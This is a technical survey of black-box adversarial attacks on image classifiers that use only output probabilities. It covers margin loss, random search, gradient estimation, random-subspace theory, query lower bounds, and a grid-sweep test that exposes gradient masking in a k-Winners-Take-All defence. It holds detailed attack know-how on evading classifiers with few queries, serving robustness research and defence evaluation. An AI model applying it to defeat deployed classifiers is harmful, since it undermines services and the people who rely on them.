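# Gradient-free adversarial attacks that use only output probabilities, and the limits of brute-force search

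## What the attacker sees and what it searches for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known cases are photographs, such as a picture of a cat that the model labels "dog" after changes too small for a person to notice. By 2004 researchers had found such inputs for the linear classifiers in spam filters, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. In 2013 two groups independently produced them for neural networks by following the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error grows as each pixel changes.

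Computing the gradient requires access to the model's internals, which many attackers don't have. For example, a company that sells image recognition over the internet returns an answer for each picture but doesn't release the model. An attacker can still send in altered pictures and compare the probabilities that come back. The number of queries (inputs sent to the model) this takes depends on how finely the attacker has to search to avoid skipping over the changes that work.

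### Scores, budgets and the margin

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, or three if the image is in colour. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) scales each value to between 0 and 1, and most later work does the same. The length of the list is the number of input dimensions, D. It is 784 for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits; 3,072 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs; and 268,203 for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels.

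From this list the network computes one raw number for each class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probabilities add up to one, and the model's label is the class with the highest probability. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order as their logits z, and ln p_a − ln p_b equals z_a − z_b for any two classes a and b. An attacker who sees every probability can therefore recover the logits, up to rounding error and a constant shared by all classes.

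The size of a "slight" change is usually measured by a norm of the difference between the altered image and the original. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between them, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition of an adversarial example as a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1, that lies within a distance epsilon of the original and gets a label other than the correct one. Epsilon is called the perturbation budget.

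L-infinity and L2 budgets cannot be compared directly. A common L-infinity budget, 8/255, lets every value move by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image move that far, the L2 length of the change is about 1.74. An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over the same image allows little more than two steps per value, but the attacker could instead use it all to move one value by half the full range. Carlini and Wagner concede that neither norm matches human eyesight very well.

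The attacker also needs a number that shows whether a change is helping. The margin loss is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others:

margin = f_y − max f_k, over all k other than y

The attack has succeeded once the margin falls below zero, and the sign of the margin is the same whether the scores f are logits or probabilities. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler loss, the probability of the correct class alone. With this loss, the probability taken from the correct class may scatter over many wrong classes without any of them becoming the most probable. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, call this class drift. They tested one attack on a network for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. It succeeded on 98.7% of images with the margin loss and on 85.0% with a loss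 that tracked only the correct class. They expect a smaller gap where there are fewer classes. By the identity above, logarithms of the probabilities give the same margin as logits, so the margin loss does not require logits, although Tariolle and Yger treat it as if it does.

The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. When Tariolle and Yger aimed the same attack at a randomly chosen wrong class, its success rate fell from 81% to 53% with the same limit on trials. Success rates for targeted and untargeted attacks are therefore not directly comparable.

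### Levels of access

In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and parameters. The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps along the gradient and returns to the allowed region after each one. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most send queries. NIST calls a black-box attack score-based if the attacker receives confidence scores or logits, and decision-based (also called label-only or hard-label) if the attacker receives only the predicted label. Some black-box attackers avoid most queries by attacking a substitute model of their own and hoping the result also works on the target, which is a different problem from searching.

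Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks, add a level of access between full scores and labels alone, where the model returns scores only for the few most likely classes. They consider this the most likely situation with deployed services, but found only one attack designed for it. If the returned scores include the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, the attacker can still compute the margin between them. If only the top class is returned, the attacker can watch its probability fall but cannot see which other class is becoming more likely.

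Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how many queries an attacker needs at each level of access. They ran targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. With all the probabilities, they succeeded on 99.2% of images, at a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top class and its probability, they succeeded on 93.6%, at 49,624 queries, and with the top label alone on 90%, at about 2.7 million. Some of the gap between the last two results reflects the methods of 2018. In a later comparison by Suya and Suri's group, with a cap of 100,000 queries, a newer label-only attack mostly beat attacks that also used the top probability.

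Queries take time and money, and a long series of nearly identical images may attract attention. Ilyas and colleagues calculated that a million queries to one commercial image filter would cost $2,400. Attacks are therefore given a query budget, the largest number of queries the attacker may make for one input. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines an attack using both a query budget and a perturbation budget. The attacker wins by pushing the margin below zero within the perturbation budget, and loses if the queries run out first.

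### Three ways of working without the gradient

Random sampling is the simplest search method. The attacker draws changes at random from the allowed region and tries each one, without using earlier results to choose later ones. If a fraction q of the allowed changes works, the chance of at least one success in n trials is 1 − (1 − q)^n, so a 95% chance takes roughly 3/q queries. If one change in a thousand works, that is about 3,000 queries. The attacker needs only the predicted label, which shows whether a trial succeeded. But in thousands of dimensions, q can be too small for any practical query budget.

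A grid search applies the same idea systematically. The attacker places B evenly spaced points on each of K axes and tries every combination, which takes up to B^K queries. Halving the spacing, or granularity, roughly doubles B and so multiplies the maximum number of queries by about 2^K. That is a factor of about two for one axis and about a thousand for ten.

Random search goes back to Rastrigin in 1963. The attacker proposes a random change to the current image, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the loss has fallen. The next proposal starts from the improved image, so gains accumulate. This makes random search different from random sampling, a distinction that Andriushchenko and colleagues note in a footnote. The attacker needs a score because the method compares the losses of two nearby images, and their labels are usually the same.

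With gradient estimation the attacker rebuilds the missing gradient from differences between scores. The direct way is to nudge each input value up and down in turn, which costs 2D queries for a single step: 6,144 on CIFAR-10 and more than half a million on a 299-by-299 colour image. Ilyas and colleagues nudge the whole image along n random directions u_i instead, and weight each direction by the resulting difference in the score F:

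gradient ≈ (1 / 2nσ) Σ_i [F(x + σu_i) − F(x − σu_i)] u_i

Here σ is the size of the nudge. The attacker then runs PGD with the estimate in place of the true gradient. Each step takes 2n queries regardless of image size. A small n gives a noisy estimate, so with a fixed query budget, the attacker can only make each step more accurate by taking fewer steps.

The choice between estimating the gradient and searching without it matters most when a defence causes gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Gradient estimates rely on tiny changes to the input, so they inherit the problem, as Andriushchenko and colleagues point out. Their random search changes input values by up to the full width of the perturbation budget, so it compares scores at points far enough apart to differ. According to the *SoK* survey, gradient estimation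 does better when the aim is the smallest possible change, while gradient-free attacks tend to do better under a fixed budget, especially in L-infinity.

Papers on score-based attacks, such as *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), usually name only two approaches, gradient estimation and random search. Random sampling is not included because it does not use the scores. The line between the two approaches is not sharp. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) lists an attack called SignHunter separately from random search, as an estimator of the gradient's signs. But SignHunter flips blocks of pixels up or down and keeps each flip that improves the score, so it would count as gradient-free in the strict sense, in which the attacker only compares scores.

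### A worked example

In this example, a model has three classes, cat, dog and fox, and the attacker starts with a picture of a cat. The attacker has four candidate changes, A to D, and any combination of them stays within the perturbation budget. The scores below are invented, and each row shows one change applied alone to the original picture.

| Input | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
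| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | cat |
| With A | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.41 | cat |
| With B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.05 | cat |
| With C | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.37 | cat |
| With D | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.17 | cat |

An attacker who sees the probabilities and uses the margin keeps B and D and rejects A and C. Change C shows class drift. It lowers the probability of "cat", so an attacker who tracked only that number would have kept it. But the probability of "fox" rose while that of "dog" fell, and the image is now further from being misclassified. Suppose the attacker next applies B and D together and the model returns 0.41 for cat, 0.50 for dog and 0.09 for fox. The margin is −0.09, and the attack has succeeded after six queries.

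An attacker who estimates the gradient would also use the results for A and C. The four changes moved the margin from its original value by +0.11 (A), −0.25 (B), +0.07 (C) and −0.13 (D), so the next step would go strongly towards B, less strongly towards D, and away from A and C.

An attacker who sees only labels has received "cat" five times. The labels give no reason to prefer B to A, and the pair that works is one of eleven possible combinations of two or more changes. Eleven is few enough to try, but twenty candidate changes have over a million combinations. An attacker with scores can still test each of the twenty changes once in twenty queries. Practical label-only attacks avoid this problem by starting elsewhere, usually from a picture the model already misclassifies, and working back towards the original.

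### Two senses of rotation

The four changes in the example were given, but in practice the attacker has to choose a set of directions in which to try changes. The word "rotation" has two unrelated meanings in this context.

In the everyday meaning the attacker turns the picture. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, combine a turn by an angle θ with a small shift. The pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

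u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

A tilted cat looks like the same cat to a person, but the change can be very large in an L2 or L-infinity norm, because pixel values change almost completely wherever a dark edge moves onto a bright background. A norm budget would rule out most such pictures, so rotation and translation attacks limit the angle and the shift instead. The attacker has only three numbers to choose, the angle θ and the shifts δu and δv, so it can search a grid of values using only the model's outputs.

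In the geometric meaning, the picture stays upright and the attacker rotates the axes along which it tries changes. The natural axes are the pixels, where one step along an axis changes one value. Guo and colleagues' attack can in principle use any set of D orthonormal directions, meaning that each has length one and all are at right angles to one another. With two pixels, a 45-degree rotation replaces "brighten the first" and "brighten the second" with "brighten both" and "brighten one while darkening the other". Because the steps are at right angles to one another, T steps of size s produce a change of L2 length at most s√T, so 25 steps of 0.1 stay within a limit of 0.5.

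Rotating the axes doesn't change the region an L2 budget allows, because that region is a ball. An L-infinity budget allows a box, and on CIFAR-10 the box's corners are about 55 times as far from its centre as the middles of its faces. How far the attacker can move in a given direction therefore depends on how the axes are oriented.

To define a random subspace, the attacker randomly rotates the input's axes and keeps only K of them. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) uses between one and six directions. It writes them as the rows of a K-by-D matrix, where D is the number of original axes, and each change it tries is a weighted sum of those rows. With nine grid points on each of six axes, the full grid has 531,441 points, which a computer can work through. With only two points on each of the 3,072 original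 axes of a CIFAR-10 image, the number of combinations has 925 digits. Keeping K small makes an exhaustive search possible, but even a finer grid cannot find an adversarial example that lies outside the chosen subspace.

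## Theory: how far random directions and random subspaces can reach

Whether a random subspace contains an adversarial example depends on how much of the model's gradient lies inside it. Simple geometry gives the answer for a locally linear model, in which the margin changes in proportion to the change δ in the input, at least within the perturbation budget:

margin(x + δ) = margin(x) + g · δ

Here g is the gradient of the margin, and g · δ is the sum of each entry of g times the matching entry of δ. A white-box attacker can compute g and step directly against it. The margin then reaches zero after a step of L2 length

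r = margin(x) / ‖g‖

No shorter L2 change succeeds. An attacker who does not know the gradient g has to make a longer one, and the ratio of the two lengths measures this disadvantage.

### One random direction

Suppose the attacker picks a random unit vector u and tries steps along both u and −u. A step of length t changes the margin by t‖g‖ times the cosine of the angle between u and g, so the attacker needs t = r / |cosine|.

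We can find the typical size of the cosine by rotating the axes so that the first one points along g. A random direction is equally likely to point anywhere, so the rotation doesn't change the distribution of u, and the cosine is now the first entry of u. The squares of u's D entries add up to one, so by symmetry each square is 1/D on average, and the cosine is typically about 1/√D in size.

The ratio 1/√D is about 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image (D = 3,072) and about 1/388 for a 224 by 224 colour image (D = 150,528). Random noise therefore has to be roughly 55 or 388 times as long as the best change. If the shortest adversarial change to a CIFAR-10 image has length 0.1, a typical random direction works only at length 5.5, which means moving each value by about a tenth of its full range.

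Individual directions vary a good deal around this figure. When D is large, the cosine is almost exactly normally distributed, with standard deviation 1/√D. About one direction in twenty requires √D/2 times the best change or less, and about one in twenty requires more than 16√D times the best change. At D = 3,072, a cosine of 0.1 is 5.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of reaching it in one draw is about 1.5 in 100 million. Even with that cosine, the attacker needs a change ten times as long as the best one.

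### Keeping the gains

An attacker who sees scores can add up small gains. Suppose the attacker draws T random orthonormal directions and takes a step of length ε/√T along each, forwards or backwards, whichever lowers the margin. Together the steps have length ε, which is the whole L2 budget. The average absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so each step lowers the margin by (ε/√T) · ‖g‖ · √(2/(πD)) on average. Over all T steps the margin falls by

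ε‖g‖ · √(2T / (πD))

A gradient step of length ε lowers a linear model's output by ε‖g‖. An attacker without the gradient who uses T random directions in D dimensions achieves a fraction √(2T/(πD)) of that reduction. With T = 307, a tenth of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the fraction is about 0.25. In a linear model, one query per direction is enough to determine which sign helps. An attack that also tests the opposite step after each failure, such as the one by Guo and colleagues, needs about 460 queries.

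Drawing directions independently works far worse than keeping each step that helps. The best of a million random directions has a cosine of only about 0.09 with the gradient, because a single draw has to be good in all 3,072 dimensions at once. A kept step only has to be better than no step, and for any direction, either the step or its opposite is. To double the cosine, an attacker who keeps gains needs four times as many directions, while one who draws independently has to raise the number of draws to the fourth power, from a million to about 10^24.

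Solving the formula for the number of directions shows that an attack on a linear model needs about (π/2) · D · (r/ε)² of them. The important quantity is the ratio of the perturbation budget ε to the shortest adversarial change r. The table gives the average number of directions for D = 3,072.

| Budget ε as a multiple of r | Cosine needed | Independent draws | Directions with kept gains |
|---|---|---|---|
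| 20 | 0.05 | about 360 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.1 | about 70 million | 48 |
| 5 | 0.2 | more than 10^28 | 193 |
| 4 | 0.25 | more than 10^44 | 302 |

Guessing perturbations blindly is reasonable when the budget is about twenty times larger than necessary, but infeasible when it is only five times larger. This difference matters little to an attacker who can see the model's output probabilities.

These figures assume that the gradient and the strongest wrong class stay the same over the whole budget. The calculation also ignores the limits of 0 and 1 on each input value, which cut some steps short, and assumes that the attacker can see very small differences in the scores. With T = 307, the average step lowers the margin by only about 1/1,200 of what a full gradient step would, so a service that rounds its probabilities coarsely would hide most such steps.

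An attacker who estimated the gradient from both the size and the sign of each score change would reach √(T/D) of the gradient step, or 0.32 for T = 307. An attacker who only compares scores uses just the sign, which multiplies that reach by √(2/π), a reduction of about 20%.

### The subspace rule

The figure √(T/D) is the best result possible within T random directions, whatever the method of search. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory generalised it to other norms. Their rule, in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), is that in a random K-dimensional subspace a budget ε works as if it were

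ε · (K/D)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and p is the norm that limits the change. For an L2 budget q is 2, and for an L-infinity budget q is 1.

The L-infinity case is the easiest to prove. The attacker can change only K of the D input values, chosen at random, and moves each by ε against the sign of its gradient entry g_i. The margin falls by ε times the sum of |g_i| over the chosen values. Each value is chosen with probability K/D, so the average fall is K/D of what changing all D values would give.

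With an L2 budget, the best change inside the subspace lies along the projection of g onto it, and the margin falls by ε times the length of that projection. If we rotate the axes so that the first K span the subspace, the squared length of the projection is the sum of K of the D squared components of g, which averages (K/D)‖g‖² over random subspaces. The factor relative to using the full gradient is therefore √(K/D), which for K = 1 equals the 1/√D of a single random direction.

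For a general p, write each change as Uz, where the columns of the matrix U are the K directions and z holds their weights. The effect on the margin is g · Uz = (Uᵀg) · z. By Hölder's inequality, its maximum over ‖z‖_p ≤ ε is ε‖Uᵀg‖_q. If the directions are K randomly chosen input values, ‖Uᵀg‖_q^q is the sum of |g_i|^q over those values, which on average is K/D times the full sum. Taking the q-th root of this average gives the factor (K/D)^(1/q).

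The last step replaces the average of a square root with the square root of the average. The error is small when K is fairly large and the gradient is spread over many values, but with only a few directions the result varies widely from one draw to the next.

The proof also needs Uz to have the same p-norm as z. In L2 any orthonormal directions satisfy this, but in L-infinity most rotated directions do not, so there the rule covers only random sets of pixels. Changing a single random pixel value gives 1/D of the effect of the best L-infinity attack, about 0.0003 on CIFAR-10. A random pattern that moves every value up or down by ε is also a single direction, but it gives about 1/√D, or 0.018, if the gradient entries are roughly normally distributed. This is 55 times as much, so an attacker with an L-infinity budget does better to spread a change over the whole image than to concentrate it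 on a few values.

When an attack is restricted to a tenth of the dimensions, the rule multiplies its effective budget by 0.32 in L2 and 0.10 in L-infinity. The largest subspaces used by Lucas and colleagues have six random directions, which gives a factor of 0.044 on a CIFAR-10 image, so an L2 budget of 0.5 works like a budget of 0.022 over all dimensions. Unless the model is far from linear, an exhaustive grid search over those six directions can succeed only on images that are already very close to the decision boundary.

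### Tests on trained networks

Godfrey and colleagues tested the rule on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a nine-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. For each test image, they chose K input values at random and ran 16 steps of PGD, changing only those values. They repeated this for 32 values each of K and ε on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and eight of each on ImageNet, where they used 10,000 images. They plotted the success rate against ε, with one curve for each K.

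The curves were far apart, but they nearly coincided when Godfrey and colleagues replaced ε with ε · K/D for L-infinity and with ε · √(K/D) for L2. This strongly supports the rule for undefended image classifiers. The evidence for rotated subspaces is weaker, because they tested subspaces drawn uniformly from all orientations only on MNIST with an L2 budget, where the results were similar.

They report that success dropped significantly only when K fell below roughly 10% of D, but this threshold depends on the attack budget. By their own rule, limiting an L-infinity attack to a tenth of the values is equivalent to cutting the budget tenfold. If the budget was more than ten times what most images needed, the cut barely lowers success, but if it was only just sufficient, success collapses well before K reaches 10%. They also counted every image the model got wrong after the attack, even those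 it had already got wrong. Their ImageNet model had a clean accuracy of about 73%, so the reported success rate starts near 27% with no attack.

With some standard step sizes, PGD never reached the edge of its budget, so the real budget was smaller than the stated one. This would have distorted the comparison, so Godfrey and colleagues derived larger steps, which for L-infinity depend on K. Anyone who compares attacks across subspaces of different sizes faces the same problem.

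Because the tests used gradients, they show which adversarial examples a subspace contains, but not how many queries an attacker without gradients would need to find them.

The rule fails for the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes. For p = 1, q is infinite and the factor becomes (K/D)^0 = 1, which would mean that the size of the subspace makes no difference. The best L1 attack on a linear model spends the whole budget on the most sensitive input value, so a random subset does worse only if it contains no value nearly as sensitive. Godfrey and colleagues estimated the loss by comparing the largest of K random values with the largest of D, assuming that gradient entries are normally distributed. On MNIST, with 784 values, this gives a factor of about 0.77 for a subset of 78 values and 0.48 for a subset of eight. The estimate matched the results reasonably well for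 the smallest subsets but overcorrected for those of low to medium size. The L1 results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are doubtful, because success fell at the largest budgets, although it should only rise as the budget grows. Godfrey and colleagues suspect that their PGD attack was working badly there.

### Curved boundaries

The L2 part of the rule is older. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that the shortest adversarial change inside a random subspace is about √(D/K) times as long as the shortest change overall. For linear classifiers, the proof gives explicit constants, which come close to one once K reaches about 250. For other classifiers, it requires the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, to be nearly flat, and the permitted curvature shrinks in proportion to K/D. The limit is stricter for smaller subspaces because an attacker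 has to travel further to reach the boundary, and a gentle bend has a larger effect over a longer distance.

Only experiments can show whether trained networks meet this condition. Fawzi and colleagues took 1,000 images for each of four networks and divided the measured ratio of lengths by √(D/K), so that a perfect match would give 1. The average was between 1.00 and 1.10 for every network, even when K was a hundredth of D. The results varied more in the smallest subspaces. On MNIST, where a hundredth of the dimensions is about eight, the standard deviation was 0.34, so an attacker can easily draw a subspace that is a third worse than average. In two-dimensional slices, the boundaries looked almost flat except where the regions of two wrong classes met. Fawzi and colleagues did not measure the full curvature, which is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions.

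Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, asked instead what share of inputs an attacker can push over the boundary from inside a given subspace. They first show that, for any t below √(K/D), a random K-dimensional subspace captures at least √(K/D) − t of the gradient's length, except with a probability of at most 2·exp(−t²D/2). With K = 307 and D = 3,072, it captures at least 0.22 of the length in all but about one draw in two million. With K = 6 the guarantee is very weak, since even the chance of capturing nothing is only bounded at 10%.

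They then show that capturing some of the gradient is enough if the gradient is strong and changes slowly. If α is the fraction captured, the share of vulnerable inputs is at least the share whose distance r from the boundary is within αε/2, minus small allowances for chance. Their experiments agree with the bounds. On a two-class version of MNIST, with the digits 0 and 8, the measured rates stayed above the predicted minimum.

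The budget must also be small enough for the gradient to remain a useful guide, and Dohmatob and colleagues explain why no proof can drop this condition. Suppose the region of wrong answers is a ball away from the input. A random line or plane through the input will usually miss the ball, and then no budget is large enough. The √(D/K) rule gives how much further the attacker must go, but it assumes that the boundary extends in every direction, so it doesn't apply to isolated pockets of error.

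Their results also help explain why some practical attacks need few queries. With about √D random directions, or 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the attacker needs a change about 20 times as long as the best one. Adversarial changes are typically so much shorter than the image itself that even one 20 times as long may be small. Guo and colleagues' attack succeeds on most ImageNet images after trying fewer than 2,000 of about 150,000 coordinates. Subspaces that follow the model's typical gradients do much better than random ones, but the attacker needs a way to learn them.

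### What a clean run of random noise proves

A long run of random noise tests without errors bounds a model's error rate under that noise, but does not by itself show that the model is safe. If N independent noisy copies of an image all keep the correct label, the tester can say with 95% confidence that this error rate, μ, is below 3/N. This follows from the rule for random sampling, that about 3/q trials give a 95% chance of a success. For 100,000 copies without an error, the bound is 3 in 100,000.

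This bound needs no assumptions about the model, but it concerns noise. The tester usually wants to know how close the nearest error is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect the two for a flat boundary. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each input value, its effect on the margin is normally distributed with standard deviation σ‖g‖. An error occurs when the effect exceeds the margin, which is r/σ standard deviations. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the error rate is Φ(−r/σ), and therefore

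r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

This formula doesn't depend on the dimension D, but the length of the noise does, at about σ√D. With σ = 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has an L2 length of about 5.5. For μ = 3/100,000, the formula gives a distance of 0.40. So 100,000 error-free samples, each about 5.5 away from the image, are compatible with an error at a distance of 0.4, inside the L2 budget of 0.5. To rule out a flat boundary at 0.5, the tester would need about ten million error-free samples with the same noise.

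Noise of this size is useful for diagnosis, but it exceeds the attack budget. An attacker limited to 0.5 has to scale the noise down by a factor of eleven, and the scaled noise would need a cosine of 0.8 with the gradient to reach a boundary 0.4 away. The large noise finds errors because it goes far beyond the limit, and the tester can use its error rate to roughly estimate the distance to the closest error.

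Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and compared the predicted distance with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most results were close to the prediction. A CIFAR-10 model trained on adversarial examples differed the most, with errors further away than predicted. Errors can also be closer than predicted for individual images. For one ImageNet picture, the formula predicted a distance of 0.246, but a targeted attack found an error at 0.189 and an untargeted attack found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

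The formula does not apply to an adversarially trained MNIST network, because the network's boundary is too far from flat. This network resisted small L-infinity changes very well, apparently by rounding pixels towards black or white, but under noise with σ = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

Without the flatness assumption, errors in noise still imply nearby errors. Ford and colleagues apply the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem, to show that if a share μ of noisy images is misclassified (and μ is below one half), then at least half of all noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, that distance is 0.23. But an absence of errors in noise does not imply that there are none nearby, since a thin error region can come right up to the clean image and contain almost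 no volume for random noise to hit.

Noise can still expose a weak defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that caused gradient masking, and none did better in noise than an undefended model. Running this test first, which requires no gradients, would have given good reason to doubt the claimed robustness.

### Lower bounds on queries

All the query counts so far are for particular methods, so a better attacker might need far fewer. Researchers in zeroth-order optimisation study how few queries can suffice to minimise a function using only its values, as a score-based attacker does with the margin. *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Loginov, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) names black-box attacks as an application. An upper bound is the number of queries with which some known method always succeeds, and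 a lower bound is the number that every method needs on the hardest function of a given type.

*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) showed that, for convex functions, which have a single valley, a method that compares two values in each step needs a number of steps proportional to D/τ² to come within τ of the minimum, and that this many are enough. Methods with gradients need about 1/τ² steps, fewer by a factor of D. If each step returns only one noisy value, the number of steps needed grows at least with D².

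For nonconvex functions such as neural networks, the usual goal is to find a stationary point, where the gradient is nearly zero. Upper bounds on the number of queries had long multiplied D by a power of 1/τ, but nobody had proved that this product was necessary. A method might conceivably spend about D queries learning the useful directions once, then reuse them for the rest of the descent. Xia and Yuan (2026), in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization*, ruled this out by building a function with a chain of about 1/τ² stages. Each stage has its own hidden direction of descent, so what a method learns in one stage is useless in the next. Every method needs on the order of D/τ² queries with exact values, and D/τ⁴ with values from randomly varying functions. Both match known upper bounds. The result holds even for methods that use randomness, adapt to earlier answers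 and query any point, provided that D is large compared with 1/τ².

The perturbation budget confines an attacker's queries to a small region. *Joint Lower Bounds for Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization on Euclidean Balls* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the number of queries needed when they are limited to a ball, and the factors for dimension and accuracy again multiply.

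Loginov and colleagues showed that when every query returns a value with fresh random noise, minimizing even a very smooth function with a single bowl-shaped minimum takes a number of queries proportional to D². Extra smoothness reduces the queries needed for a given accuracy, but the number still grows as D². Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Rates for Highly Smooth Strongly Convex Zeroth-Order Optimization*, reached the same rate independently. On a CIFAR-10 image, going from D to D² multiplies the number of queries by up to 3,072, which suggests why a defender might add noise to the scores. But the exponent depends on the shape of the search region, and Loginov and colleagues need only slightly more than D queries when it is an L1 ball.

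*Exponential Deterministic Query Complexity of Goldstein Stationarity* (2026) shows that search methods that make no random choices, such as grid search, need a number of queries that grows exponentially with D to reach a fixed accuracy on functions that may have sharp corners. Randomised methods need at most a number proportional to D for the same kind of function, according to the upper bounds that Xia and Yuan list.

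These bounds are for reaching a minimum or a stationary point of the hardest functions of each type, so they don't show that a particular network is hard to attack. The attacker needs only a negative margin, which a small decrease may be enough to reach. In the linear model the number of directions is also proportional to D, but the factor (r/ε)² can make it very small. For a network whose shortest adversarial change is a twentieth of the budget, it came to 12 directions out of 3,072.

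*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs. It treats black-box and white-box access as two ends of a scale set by the number of queries, since an attacker with unlimited queries would eventually know the whole classifier. The bound depends on the entropy of the decision boundaries, which measures the attacker's uncertainty about where the boundary lies before making any queries. The bound is much weaker for an attacker who already has a good idea of the boundary, for instance from training a similar model.

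## Exhaustive trials: grids and samples in small random subspaces

In a space with only a few dimensions, an attacker can try nearly every possible change without using gradients or scores. Lucas and colleagues used this idea in a test for defences called Subspace Grid-sweep. It is meant to check other attacks and is not an efficient attack itself. If this search finds adversarial examples that PGD misses in the same small space, the model's gradients are misleading, and its resistance to PGD is poor evidence of robustness.

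### The procedure

The test has four steps.

1. Draw K random orthonormal directions, with K between 1 and 6. The changes within an L2 budget ε then form a K-dimensional ball of radius ε.
2. Place B evenly spaced points on each axis and query the model at every combination inside the budget. With an L-infinity budget that means B^K queries. With an L2 budget it takes fewer, because the corners of the grid stick out of the ball.
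3. Query the same number of random points in the same subspace. Some of them may land in regions that the grid misses, either between its points or close to the surface of the ball.
4. Run PGD confined to the same subspace, with 1, 10 and 20 restarts from different starting points.

The evaluator then compares the sets of inputs for which each method found at least one adversarial example.

The defence has to give the same answer every time it receives the same input. Lucas and colleagues found that repeating a query can make a randomised defence err, so some chance errors in half a million queries would look like successful attacks. They recommend fixing the random numbers and testing the resulting deterministic version.

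### A defence that hides its gradients

Lucas and colleagues tried the method on k-Winners-Take-All. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) had proposed this defence to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated". Layers in an ordinary network usually set negative values to zero and keep the rest, but a k-Winners-Take-All layer keeps only its k largest values. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are the k largest, which makes the output jump.

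*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows that the margin along a random direction stays roughly constant, jumps to a new level, and stays there until it jumps again, all within changes of 0.1% of the input. The gradient describes the slope on one of these plateaus but does not predict the next jump.

Lucas and colleagues ran the sweep on an undefended network and on one with the defence, with an L2 budget of 0.5. The tables give the share of vulnerable inputs that each method found, where "vulnerable" means that at least one of the methods succeeded. This is the undefended network:

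| K | B | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 restarts | PGD, 20 restarts | Grid | Random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 51 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

And this is the network with k-Winners-Take-All:

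| K | B | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 restarts | PGD, 20 restarts | Grid | Random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 51 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

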